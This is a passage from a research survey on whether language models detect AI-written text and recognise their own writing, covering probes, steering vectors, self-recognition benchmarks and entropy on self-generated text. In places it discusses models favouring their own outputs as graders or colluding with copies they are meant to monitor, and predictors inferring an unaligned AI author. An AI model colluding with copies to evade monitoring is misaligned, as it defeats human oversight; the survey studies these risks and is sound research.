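Two of Laubrock's control experiments matter more for measurement than the gap itself. One compares the probes with a word-frequency baseline. A classifier using only single words and word pairs reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, above the probes' median, and an AUC of at least 99% on the other two collections. Even averaging the tokens' input embeddings, which represent each token before the network processes it, gave a d' of 1.48 on the chat messages. We can therefore explain the probes' performance by assuming only that the model's state preserves which words the text contained.

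In the other control, Laubrock took probes trained on the newspaper segments and applied them unchanged to the chat messages. Their median d' was −0.46 in the two Gemma models, and Qwen3 gave similar values. The probes had found real differences between AI news and human news, but those differences were reversed in the chat messages. Probes trained on chat messages transferred to news weakly but with the correct sign (median d' between 0.37 and 0.87).

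Word-frequency classifiers trained on a separate set of news articles also reversed on the chat messages, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than from a quirk of the networks. AI-written news articles and AI imitations of a student in a group chat contain different traces of their author, and no single "AI author" direction held across these genres.

Quaremba and colleagues found contrary evidence. Their probes kept an average AUC between 81% and 99% on kinds of text they had not been trained on. For example, probes trained on social-media posts in other languages reached 88% on German ones. The directions they found were very similar within each benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks, which suggests a shared direction for machine text. The probes' scores also rose with the amount of AI editing in a human text, although the probes had been trained only on texts labelled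 as either human or machine.

The two results may be compatible, because they come from different kinds of text. Each transfer test that Quaremba and colleagues scored stayed within one benchmark, for instance from restaurant reviews to scientific abstracts, where one team had assembled both sets. Laubrock's chat messages came from recent models told to write like a particular kind of person, and human readers had criticised some of the drafts for sounding like AI before the final version. A direction might well work on much ordinary AI prose and fail on AI prose written to sound different. Quaremba and colleagues say their results don't establish a universal direction.

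For author belief, this violates what Herrmann and Levinstein called uniformity, the requirement that a measure work the same way across subjects. It also matters for the feared effect of quality, because polishing a text changes its vocabulary and formality, much as moving from a chat to a newspaper does. If a probe's AI score rises with polish, the model's estimate of the author may have changed, or the probe may have learned from texts in which formal words were associated with AI authorship. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs human and AI texts at every level of polish and must check that the probe separates them at each level.

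### What the answers treated as signs of AI

Laubrock computed 34 properties of each chat message, such as word length, readability and the share of verbs, and checked which ones correlated with the models' answers. Most of the post-trained models were more likely to answer "AI" when a message had long words, many adjectives and nouns, and poor readability. This was backwards for this collection, where the students' messages had more adjectives and long words, and the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary.

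He summarised this with a matching index, which is 1 if a judge weights the properties exactly according to their real connection with authorship and −1 if it weights them the opposite way. On held-out messages, the index was −0.49 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus after fine-tuning. Qwen3 already had an index of −0.53 as a base model, so post-training didn't create the pattern there. OLMo 2 went the other way, to +0.37, and was the only model whose answers on the chat messages improved.

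Laubrock tentatively suggests that the models rely on an outdated stereotype. Earlier assistants wrote formally and impersonally, and much writing about AI describes them that way, but current models can imitate a group chat. If models instead took an assistant's formal style to be human because it was familiar, we would expect the opposite pattern. The analysis is correlational, and many of the properties occur together, so it can't show which of them drove the answers.

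If the pattern is general, it could create the appearance of the feared shift without a real one. Asking for high quality tends to produce longer words and denser sentences, so a model that associates these with AI would give higher log-odds of an AI author for polished text, whoever wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of experts and amateurs could reveal this stereotype.

### Telling the model how many texts are AI

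Log-odds can be read as a belief only if they respond to evidence by roughly the right amount. Laubrock tested this with evidence of known strength. He added a sentence to the prompt stating that AIs had generated about 20% of the texts in the study, or about 80% in another condition. Going from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal judge's log-odds should therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for every text, whatever evidence the text contains.

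The base models shifted their log odds too little, by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. This resembles what Imran and colleagues found when they compared base models with Bayes' rule on other topics. Five of the six post-trained models shifted their log odds too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted them by 1.21. The correct update was to multiply the odds by 16, but the post-trained Gemma 3 12B multiplied them by about 56,000 and the Gemma 3 4B base model by 1.2.

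Part of the difference arises because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general, so the differences between the same texts were also several times larger than in base models. Relative to this spread, the stated share still had more weight after post-training in five of the six models, but the difference from base models was much smaller. When Laubrock reversed the order of the two shares in the sentence, which an ideal judge would ignore, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat such a sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the answer the user expects.

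So a shift of 1 nat after a text is polished could reflect a large change in one model's estimate of the author and a trivial change in another's. One possible correction is to calibrate each model's shift against its response to the stated share. If a base model moves by 0.5 nats when the prior odds change sixteenfold, and also by 0.5 nats when the text gets more polished, then the polish is equivalent to about a sixteenfold change in the odds for that model. This is more plausible for base models, whose response to the stated share was nearly the same for every text, than for post-trained ones, whose response varied with the text and the wording. The correction also assumes that a model puts the stated share and the style of a text on the same scale, which the experiment didn't test.

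These problems affect the direction of a shift less than its size. Laubrock found that every shift in the average response to the stated share was in the correct direction. But when the text was the evidence, even the direction was often wrong.

### Where post-training changes the answer

The models' answers depend on how they represent the text and on the readout, the step that carries that information to the answer. To find out which of these post-training had changed, Laubrock exchanged internal states between two versions of the same model, a method called activation patching. Both versions process the same prompt. At a chosen layer, the program replaces one version's states at selected tokens with the other version's states, then continues the computation. If the answers become more like the other version's, the exchanged states contained the difference between the two.

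Apertus, which has 32 layers, gives the clearest example. On the textbook summaries, the base model had a d' of 0.43, and the fine-tuned version had a d' of −0.04. The exchanges at layer 16 had the following results.

- When the fine-tuned version received the base model's states for the text itself, its d' stayed near chance, at −0.11.
- When it received the base model's states for the tokens after the text (the question and the cue "Answer:"), its d' rose to 0.41.
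- The base model kept its 0.43 with the fine-tuned version's text states, and fell to −0.42 with its states after the text.

OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this layer. By the middle of the network, the two versions' states for the text were interchangeable, and the difference lay in the tokens where the model processes the question. Probe results support this, since a probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other at the tokens of the text, but much less well at the last token, where the model forms its answer.

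The results are less clear in the lower layers. Up to layer 12, the text states in Apertus carried between a fifth and two thirds of the difference between the versions, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange. In OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer. Laubrock also built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. Eight base layers under 24 fine-tuned ones were enough to bring Apertus back to the base level, so the weights responsible are early in the network. But some hybrids did better or worse than both of the models they came from, so they are an uncertain guide to what happens in an intact model. Patching is also limited, because it locates the difference at a given layer when the computation that produced it may happen in an earlier one.

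Laubrock studied authorship in only these two models because he needed checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning that clearly differed. He also tried pushing the state at the last token toward that of the AI texts, in 17 combinations of model, layer and collection. In six of them, this changed the answer more than pushes in control directions did, and each time the model became more likely to answer "human". He points out that this result nearly follows from the negative d' itself, so it is weaker evidence for an inverted readout than it seems.

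A model continuing a document isn't being asked who wrote it, so it may not use the readout that failed here. It might therefore continue an AI's text as an AI would, even if it can't answer the question when asked. Training it to answer well might not change how it writes at all.

### What training teaches the answer

Other researchers can't rerun the authorship experiments because the newspaper texts are confidential, the human summaries are under copyright, and Laubrock hasn't yet asked the students for consent to publish their messages. So he repeated the main analyses with public data, including pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

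Post-training helped with negated statements. Probes separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly or nearly so in every model, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d' of −0.88, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning it scored 4.54, the maximum for this set. OLMo 2 rose from 0.80 to 3.36, while the base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already made no errors. The result was less conclusive for hotel reviews, some written by guests and some by people paid to invent a stay. Probes reached a d' of 2.5 to 3.0, but the models' answers stayed between 0 and 0.86, and post-training changed them in no consistent direction.

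The fine-tuning data offer a possible reason. Laubrock ran a keyword search on the data for OLMo 2 and a sample of the data for Apertus. He found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Because a keyword search can miss such requests and two datasets can't establish a cause, he then ran an experiment.

He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original fine-tuning data, plus about 2,000 questions about who wrote German news texts. The labels for these questions were correct, random, or based only on formality, depending on the version. Another version used an unrelated question about the same texts. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

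| Test texts | No added questions | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

After training on two thousand correct labels, a model that had answered at chance became good at judging who wrote news, including news by a generator it had not trained on. It also improved on textbook summaries. On chat messages, the same training pushed its answers below chance, although a probe inside the trained model still separated those messages by authorship with a d' of 1.32. The model still had the information about chats, but it had learned to answer from the features that mark AI news, which are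 misleading in chats.

Laubrock confirmed this for individual messages. He trained a probe for news authorship on the original base model and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct news labels, and 0.04 with the answers of those trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well and added little to the probe's predictions. So the trained models relied on something in the network's representation that word frequencies don't fully capture, even though those frequencies are enough to tell the texts apart.

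The experiment shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of the readout. It doesn't explain the original decline, because the version without added questions stayed close to the base model and didn't reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The result also suggests that it is risky to train a model to answer authorship questions better and then use its answers to measure its beliefs, because the answers may be confidently reversed on a kind of text outside the training set.

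### Why frontier models do better

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports that the best closed models label prose as human or AI with 94% to 95% accuracy. Its experiment differs from Laubrock's in at least four ways, each of which could matter.

Their documents averaged 751 words, thirty times the length of a chat message in Laubrock's collection, and longer texts contain more evidence. Length can't be the full explanation, because the small models also failed on textbook summaries that word frequencies separated almost perfectly. Language may also contribute, since Laubrock's texts and questions were all in German, while the near-zero rates of mislabelling human prose as AI that Desai and colleagues report come only from English texts.

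The model's size and generation may also matter. Laubrock's models had at most 12 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024, correctly labelled the prose in 30.5% of a sample of 860 documents. Always answering "human" would have scored 32%, since about two thirds of the documents contained AI prose. The low score may therefore reflect a bias toward answering "human" more than an inability to tell the texts apart, but we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

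The strongest models reasoned before they answered. They were prompted to give observations, quotations and an argument before a verdict. Desai and colleagues found that asking for explanations raised accuracy. Laubrock instead measured the probabilities of the first word, leaving the reasoning space empty for models that normally reason first. His procedure comes closer to measuring an implicit belief, because any argument the model wrote would become evidence in the prompt.

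Three models appear in both studies, which allows a rough check on these explanations. In Desai and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.4 labelled the prose correctly in 81.0% of documents, Claude Opus 4.6 in 84.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 84.5%. In a pilot, Laubrock gave these three and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini the German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any prompt. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of the messages it had written, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Model size can't explain the contrast, since the same models appear in both studies. Length, language, the chat genre and the differences between the prompts are still possible explanations, but neither study varied them one at a time.

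The pilot also recorded each model's confidence in its answers. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of 20% to 34%, well below chance, as with the small open models. GPT-5.4 reached 53% to 73%, and Opus 4.6 reached 69% to 90% (a d' of about 0.7 to 1.8). Opus 4.6 answered "human" for nearly every message, but its confidence tended to be lower when an AI had written the message. Its answers alone would have suggested that it couldn't distinguish AI messages from human ones.

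## Do models recognise their own text when asked?

Asking a model "Did you write this?" is narrower than asking "Did an AI write this?". Researchers have mostly asked the narrower question for reasons unrelated to prediction. They worry that a model that recognises its own text might favour it when grading answers, or collude with copies of itself that it is supposed to monitor. The question matters for measuring author belief because the model is one of the candidate authors.

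### Three test formats

Most experiments use one of three formats.

- **Single text.** The model sees one text and answers yes or no.
- **Pair.** The model sees two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote.
- **Naming.** The model sees one text and a list of models, and names the one that generated it.

Scores from different formats can't be compared directly. Suppose ten models write 100 texts each, and one of them answers "no" whenever it is asked if it wrote a text. It is right about the 900 texts by others and wrong about its own 100, so it scores 90%. On a pool with equal numbers of its own and other texts, the same behaviour scores 50%. When the model has to pick its own text from a pair, it can't answer "no". If it always picks the first text, it scores 50%, provided researchers show every pair in both orders. In the naming format, a model that never names itself can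 score up to 90%, while one that always names itself scores 10%.

As with d', researchers can remove this bias from the single-text format by checking only whether "yes" is more probable after the model's own text than after someone else's.

### Conflicting results

The first results came from models that developers have since replaced. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models write summaries and then pick out their own. Several did better than chance without special training, and GPT-4 reliably distinguished its own text from human text, whether it was shown a single text or a pair. Recognition was also correlated with a preference for the model's own summaries.

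Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, the models in that study picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) asked models to tell their own continuation of a text from the human original. Only some models did clearly better than chance.

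*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and then every model judged all the texts. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes", while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts. When the models had to name the generator, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, which is about chance. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves.

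Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at self-recognition, but their yes-or-no scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose a model claims 60% of its own texts and disclaims 60% of the others. It has some ability to recognise its own text, but its accuracy is 60%, far below the baseline. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of its own texts a model claims with the share of its claims that are right. No model's F1 reached 30%, but the model in this example would score only 23%.

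The naming results are harder to explain away, although this format also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because it believed no such model existed yet. Reluctance to claim authorship may also have affected the results. In one written explanation, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

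Smaller open models also do badly when judging one text at a time. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models with about 8 billion parameters could recognise their own texts among texts by people, ChatGPT and one another. Average accuracy was 39.4% for Qwen3, 48.7% for Llama 3.1 and 48.8% for a DeepSeek version of Qwen3.

The internal states of these models nevertheless differed between their own texts and other texts. Zhou and colleagues used the final layer's states to build one subspace for a model's own texts and another for texts from the other source. They assigned each new text to the subspace its state projected onto more strongly, then edited the state so that the model gave the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83.3%, 66.2% and 88.0%. The edited answers repeat the output of the researchers' classifier, so, like Laubrock's probes, they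 show only that the states contain information about the source.

The most recent benchmark, *AwarenessBench* by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests 18 models, the newest from 2025, on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. For self-recognition, it adapts the task of Laine and colleagues. A model continues a 128-character opening, and the researchers present its continuation and the human original as the work of two numbered entities. In one part of the task, the model says which entity it is. In the other, it sees a new pair of texts and matches them to the same two entities. Guessing scores 50%, and three people who tried the task in a pilot made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on every ability. The other 17 each fell short on at least one ability, though not necessarily self-recognition. A model can do the second part of the task by matching styles,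 without knowing which entity it is.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in test format. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 21 models in several formats, using texts from summarisation, coding, open conversation and safety-related questions. They weighted accuracy on a model's own texts and on other texts equally, so a model that always answered "no" scored 50%. Median accuracy was higher when models saw a pair of texts than when they saw a single text, but results with pairs also varied more between models. Median accuracy was also higher when the user's message quoted the texts than when the researchers inserted them as the model's own earlier replies, even though that is where a model's own text normally appears.

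### Quality as a cue

Davidson and colleagues' explanation has held up well. Suppose a model cannot recognise its own style and claims to have written whichever of two texts it thinks is better. If it prefers its own text in 80% of pairs against a weak model, 50% against an equal one and 20% against a stronger one, those are also its recognition scores. Its average score then depends entirely on which other models the researchers chose.

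St. Amand and colleagues found much the same pattern. They measured each model's general quality by its Elo rating, which the Arena leaderboard derives from people's votes between pairs of answers. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker rivals but scored below chance against stronger ones. Scores below chance are expected if models use quality as a cue, but hard to explain if they simply cannot recognise their own style.

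They used three controls to separate recognition from judged quality.

1. **A matched question.** They asked which text was better, in a prompt otherwise nearly identical to the one that asked which text the model had written. With pairs, the preference scores accounted for between 61% and 89% of the variation in recognition scores, depending on the kind of text. With single texts the figure ranged from 4% to 75%, partly because all the scores were closer to chance.
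2. **Equal ratings.** They fitted a line to each model's recognition scores and read off its value for a rival with the same Elo rating. With pairs quoted in the user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50%, 17 of them reliably. With single texts inserted as the model's own replies, only 8 of 12 were above 50%, and all 12 were within five points of it.
3. **Close rivals only.** They kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model about 53% of the time. Some models stayed above chance, but too few comparisons were left to be conclusive.

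The second control suggests that many models have some ability beyond judging quality. But Elo ratings reflect human preferences, and a model may rate its own texts higher than people do. It would then score above 50% against an equally rated rival by claiming whichever text it rated higher, without recognising its own.

The matched question avoids this problem because it uses the model's own judgement of quality, but recognition may also influence preference. When St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, the models also came to rate that text higher. When comparing pairs of texts, they chose their own as the better one more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. If a model prefers a text because it recognises it as its own, subtracting everything that preference explains also removes genuine recognition.

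A more direct test would be to take the pairs in which a model rated the other text higher and count how often it still picked its own text as the one it had written. A model that relied only on quality would do this only because of noise in its judgements.

The quality cue confounds measurements of self-recognition, but it is directly relevant to author belief. In the written reasoning Bai and colleagues examined, four models often called GPT, Claude and Gemini "top-tier" and associated good writing with them. Across all ten models, between 94% and 98% of guesses went to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. So the quality of a text seems to affect which author a post-trained model names. But AIs wrote every text in this experiment and in that of St. Amand and colleagues, so neither shows whether better writing can move a model's answer from a human to an AI.

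### A post-trained model and its base model

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, 2024) studies one small post-trained model in detail and compares it with its base model. (Arjun Panickssery led the earlier work on summaries.) The 2024 paper uses two sets of news summaries, a set of answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of texts such as Reddit posts, with at least 1,000 texts in each set.

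When the post-trained model compared pairs of texts that the researchers had trimmed to the same length, it could tell its own text from human text but could barely tell it from text by other post-trained models. Before the trimming, it had seemed to recognise its text even against other AIs, but it was using length as a cue because its texts were often longer.

With single texts, they compared the probability of "yes" after the model's own text with the probability after the human one, where chance is 50%. They normally included the source article and the instructions given to the writer, but left both out in a further test with the post-trained model.

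| Texts | Base model | Post-trained model | Post-trained model, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 50.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| One-sentence news summaries (BBC) | 50.3% | 61.0% | 40.6% |
| Answers from Wikipedia articles | 49.5% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 48.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% |

The post-trained model beat chance by modest margins on three of the four sets, while the base model did not beat chance on any. Context mattered for the one-sentence summaries, where the post-trained model did worse than chance without it. On the much longer continuations, it beat chance from the text alone.

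The post-trained model could have done far better by using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, computed from the average log-probability the model assigns to the text's tokens. Its own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so it would have been right 99% of the time by always picking the text with lower perplexity. But the model's choices between these texts were almost uncorrelated with their relative perplexity (−0.04), and no comparison in the experiment gave a correlation above 0.16.

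Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the post-trained model relied instead on knowledge of its own writing acquired in post-training. The base model had no experience of its own writing, since its training text can't include the output of a model that didn't exist yet. Its results on the untrimmed news summaries fit this explanation. The base model also used length as a cue there, but it attributed the longer text to someone else when its own texts were in fact longer.

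### The self-authorship vector

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the internal state behind the post-trained model's claims. They chose 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had correctly answered who wrote each. They averaged the difference between its internal states for the two kinds of text, then subtracted the parts associated merely with outputting particular words, such as "Yes" or "I". This gave a vector for each of the model's 32 layers. They tested the most effective one, from layer 16, in three ways.

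- **Steering.** Adding the vector to the model's states while it answered, at layers 14 to 16 and moderate strength, made it claim every text. Subtracting the vector made it deny every text. The true author made no difference.
- **Removal.** Erasing this direction at layer 16 cut the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. It had no effect on the base model or on unrelated questions with the same answer format.
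- **Colouring.** They added the vector only to the tokens of the text under judgement and left the answer token alone. This also changed the answers, and in pairs it could switch the model's choice to the coloured text.

The effect also appeared in open-ended answers. When asked who wrote a passage about election lawsuits, the model guessed a journalist, but with steering it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Steering also made it claim to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot. The vector therefore seems to relate to the model's idea of itself as well as its writing style.

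These experiments show that the vector can control the model's answers about authorship, but they show less about how the model recognises a text. The model had answered correctly in all 290 pairs, so it claimed exactly the texts it had written, and the vector could represent either actual authorship or the claim of it. Erasing the vector's direction from the tokens of the text lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 56% to 58% of single-text trials, compared with about 50% expected from an irrelevant change. So the model seems to rely on this direction a good deal when it states a claim, but only a little when it reads the text.

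The vector would also be a doubtful measure of a model's belief about who wrote a text. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and the texts that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. Steering with it at very high strength produced nonsense that kept repeating the word "good". A friendlier text could therefore score higher, whoever wrote it.

### What "I wrote this" means for a predictor

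The word "you" in the question may not refer to the network. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct one-sentence news summaries from many sources, about 30 from each. The model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. But it assigned about the same probability to summaries by its base model as to its own, and only 0.05 to summaries it had written itself under the instruction "You are pirate".

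Taken literally, both of the model's answers were wrong, because the base model is a different network and the pirate was the same network. The answers make sense if "I" means the Assistant, the character the model learns to play in post-training, and the model says yes to any text the Assistant could have written. When G. had the network judge texts in the role of other characters, each character claimed its own summaries with an average probability of 0.78. These results come from one model and a small number of texts, but they fit the view of Marks and colleagues that a language model writes the words of characters. If that view is right, "I wrote this" is the model's prediction of what its current character would say.

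The claim "I wrote this" is also much narrower than the belief that matters to the argument for worry, which is that an AI wrote the text. Suppose a model gives a text a 5% chance of being its own, a 90% chance of being another AI's and a 5% chance of being a person's. Its log-odds for "I wrote this" are −2.94, but its log-odds for an AI author are +2.94. The model can therefore honestly answer "no" while being nearly certain that an AI wrote the text. A rise in "yes" answers is equally ambiguous, because the added probability may have come from the share assigned to other AIs, leaving the human share unchanged.

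A predictor could also make the feared shift without recognising itself, because it only needs to expect text from some AI. So neither the failures that Bai and colleagues report nor the successes of post-trained models are evidence of whether a predictor makes that shift.

The base model's failure is the main obstacle to applying these results to predictors. Explicit self-recognition appeared only after post-training, so it is evidence about assistants and says very little about models that have only learned to continue documents. A base model that reads "Did you write this?" has to predict the answer of whoever the document is addressing, and nothing indicates that "you" means the network doing the predicting. But it may still distinguish between authors. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the base model's states, too, lay further along the self-authorship vector for AI-written text than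 for human text, although this was unrelated to its answers. Measurements that require no answer may therefore suit predictors better. For instance, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's predictions is lower on its own text than on other models' text.

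## Does a model react to its own text without being asked?

Once a language model has generated a few paragraphs, most of its input is text it wrote. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could cause problems for a predictive model. If the model inferred that it had written the text so far, it might also infer that it would write the rest. It would then be predicting its own output, so any output would be a correct prediction.

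Some predictions of a person's text are better than others because the person's habits determine how often each word comes next, but when the model is the author, its own probabilities determine this. If it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "yes" will follow half the time, and if it gives 99%, "yes" will follow 99% of the time. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in the penalty that training would impose, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. If "no" is the only alternative, the average penalty is 0.69 nats at 50% and 0.06 nats at 99%. A predictor that minimized this penalty would therefore become very confident, and it could be confident in any continuation.

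Pre-training doesn't reward a model for reacting to its own text, because the documents already exist and the model's outputs don't change its later inputs. Pre-training doesn't discourage this behaviour either, so whether a model reacts depends on how it generalises to a situation that didn't occur in training.

### Checking and producing

A perfect predictor could not tell its own text from real documents, because the two would look exactly alike. The problem arises only if a predictor is better at recognizing its own text than at generating text that passes for real. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to usually be the case because some things are easier to check than to produce, but they grant that the opposite may be true for some problems.

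Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. Suppose a predictor writes a news report that announces the factors. It can't compute them, so it makes up two numbers. Multiplying them is easy, and a wrong product shows that the report is not genuine. But a hoaxer or another AI could have written the same report, so the predictor would need more evidence to conclude that it was the author.

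Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a capable predictor from noticing that a text is its own. They put more hope in a model that treats its own text as if it had appeared on the internet and predicts what would follow it there. They also expect developers to work on the problem for commercial reasons, because a model for which any output counts as correct is useless.

A related problem, which they consider more dangerous, is that a predictor's own text may lead it to predict an AI author in general. Suppose researchers have a predictor simulate a year of research, then use the result as the starting point in a new prompt. A year of research that appears overnight is very unlikely to be human work, and each repetition makes a human author less likely. Eventually the predictor would correctly infer that a predictive model wrote the text, but it might not predict that the model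 is aligned.

### Confidence as an unprompted measure

Any test of this argument should avoid asking the model who wrote the text, because the question would add evidence to the prompt. Entropy offers a way to do this. It measures how widely a model spreads its prediction for the next token:

H = −sum over tokens of p × log p

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each. A researcher runs a finished text through the model, computes the entropy of its prediction at every position and takes the average.

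In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey used entropy to test whether models react to on-policy text (text they generated themselves). They first had post-trained models converse with a small model that played the user. Entropy was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But chat replies and web pages differ in format and subject as well as in author.

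G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been the easiest to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those.

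The effect depended only partly on the chat format. Llama's entropy was also lowest on its own answers when they appeared in the user's turn or without any chat markers, but the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

The abstract says on-policy entropy is a third to a quarter of off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes", but the experiment on size supports a narrower claim. In models of about 2 billion parameters, entropy was about the same on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. Entropy on their own text became lower relative to entropy on other models' text with each larger size class, and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower at about 70 billion parameters.

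### Base models show no gap

G. and Lindsey also ran the same answers through the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Its entropy was nearly the same on the Llama answers as on the others, and the chat format made only a modest difference.

However, the Llama answers came from the post-trained version, so this comparison doesn't show how the base model reacts to text it generated itself. An experiment with OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training, comes closer to testing this. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on the five other models' answers.

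| Training stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn | Own text without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy | Higher entropy |
| After preference training (DPO) | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap |

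DPO teaches a model to favour the better of two given answers. Like supervised fine-tuning, it needs no text from the model itself, so a model can come to react to its own text without having trained on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself.

The base-model results are the most relevant to the self-prediction argument because base models are the closest thing to pure predictors. These results count only weakly against the argument. The OLMo experiment compared a base model's own text with polished answers by post-trained models. Base models tend to wander, which could raise entropy on their own text enough to hide a small effect. The argument is also consistent with any prediction once a model has identified itself, including one with unchanged entropy. And since the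 gap grew with size among post-trained models, a much larger base model might behave differently.

The results are even weaker evidence about whether base models distinguish AI authors from human ones, because AIs wrote every answer in the comparison. A base model could give every answer a 95% probability of having an AI author and still react the same way to Llama's answers as to Qwen's. To test for that belief, a researcher would need people's answers to the same 20 questions, in the same format and at a similar length.

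Even then, entropy would measure only how confident a prediction is, not which author the model is predicting. Entropy may be the same when a model predicts that a lawyer will copy out a standard contract as when it predicts that a chatbot will finish a stock phrase.

### Predictable text makes a model more confident

A model can also react to its own text without identifying the author, because that text is often unusually predictable. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and entropy is the average surprise under the model's probabilities. Suppose only two tokens can come next, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The entropy is 0.50 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the tokens with these probabilities, so their average surprise is also 0.50. Sampling at a temperature of zero always picks the more likely token, which has a surprise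 of only 0.22. Text generated at a low temperature therefore has consistently lower surprise than the model's entropy.

G. and Lindsey had the Llama base model continue web pages at different temperatures. As the text grew longer, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

They then examined single steps. They kept the preceding text fixed, added one token that was more or less surprising, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With S for the token's surprise, and H and H′ for the entropy before and after, the results roughly followed a straight line:

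(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity, a, was similar in the base and post-trained models on web text and in the post-trained model in a chat. The constant, β, was near zero in both models on web text but strongly negative in the post-trained model in a chat. In a chat, then, the model grew more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. In the example above, where H = 0.50 and S = 0.22, suppose that a is 0.2. Entropy then falls by 11%, to 0.44, if β is zero, and by 41%, to 0.29, if β is −0.3. G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements at the start of the assistant's reply, so part of the drop in a chat may be specific to how replies start.

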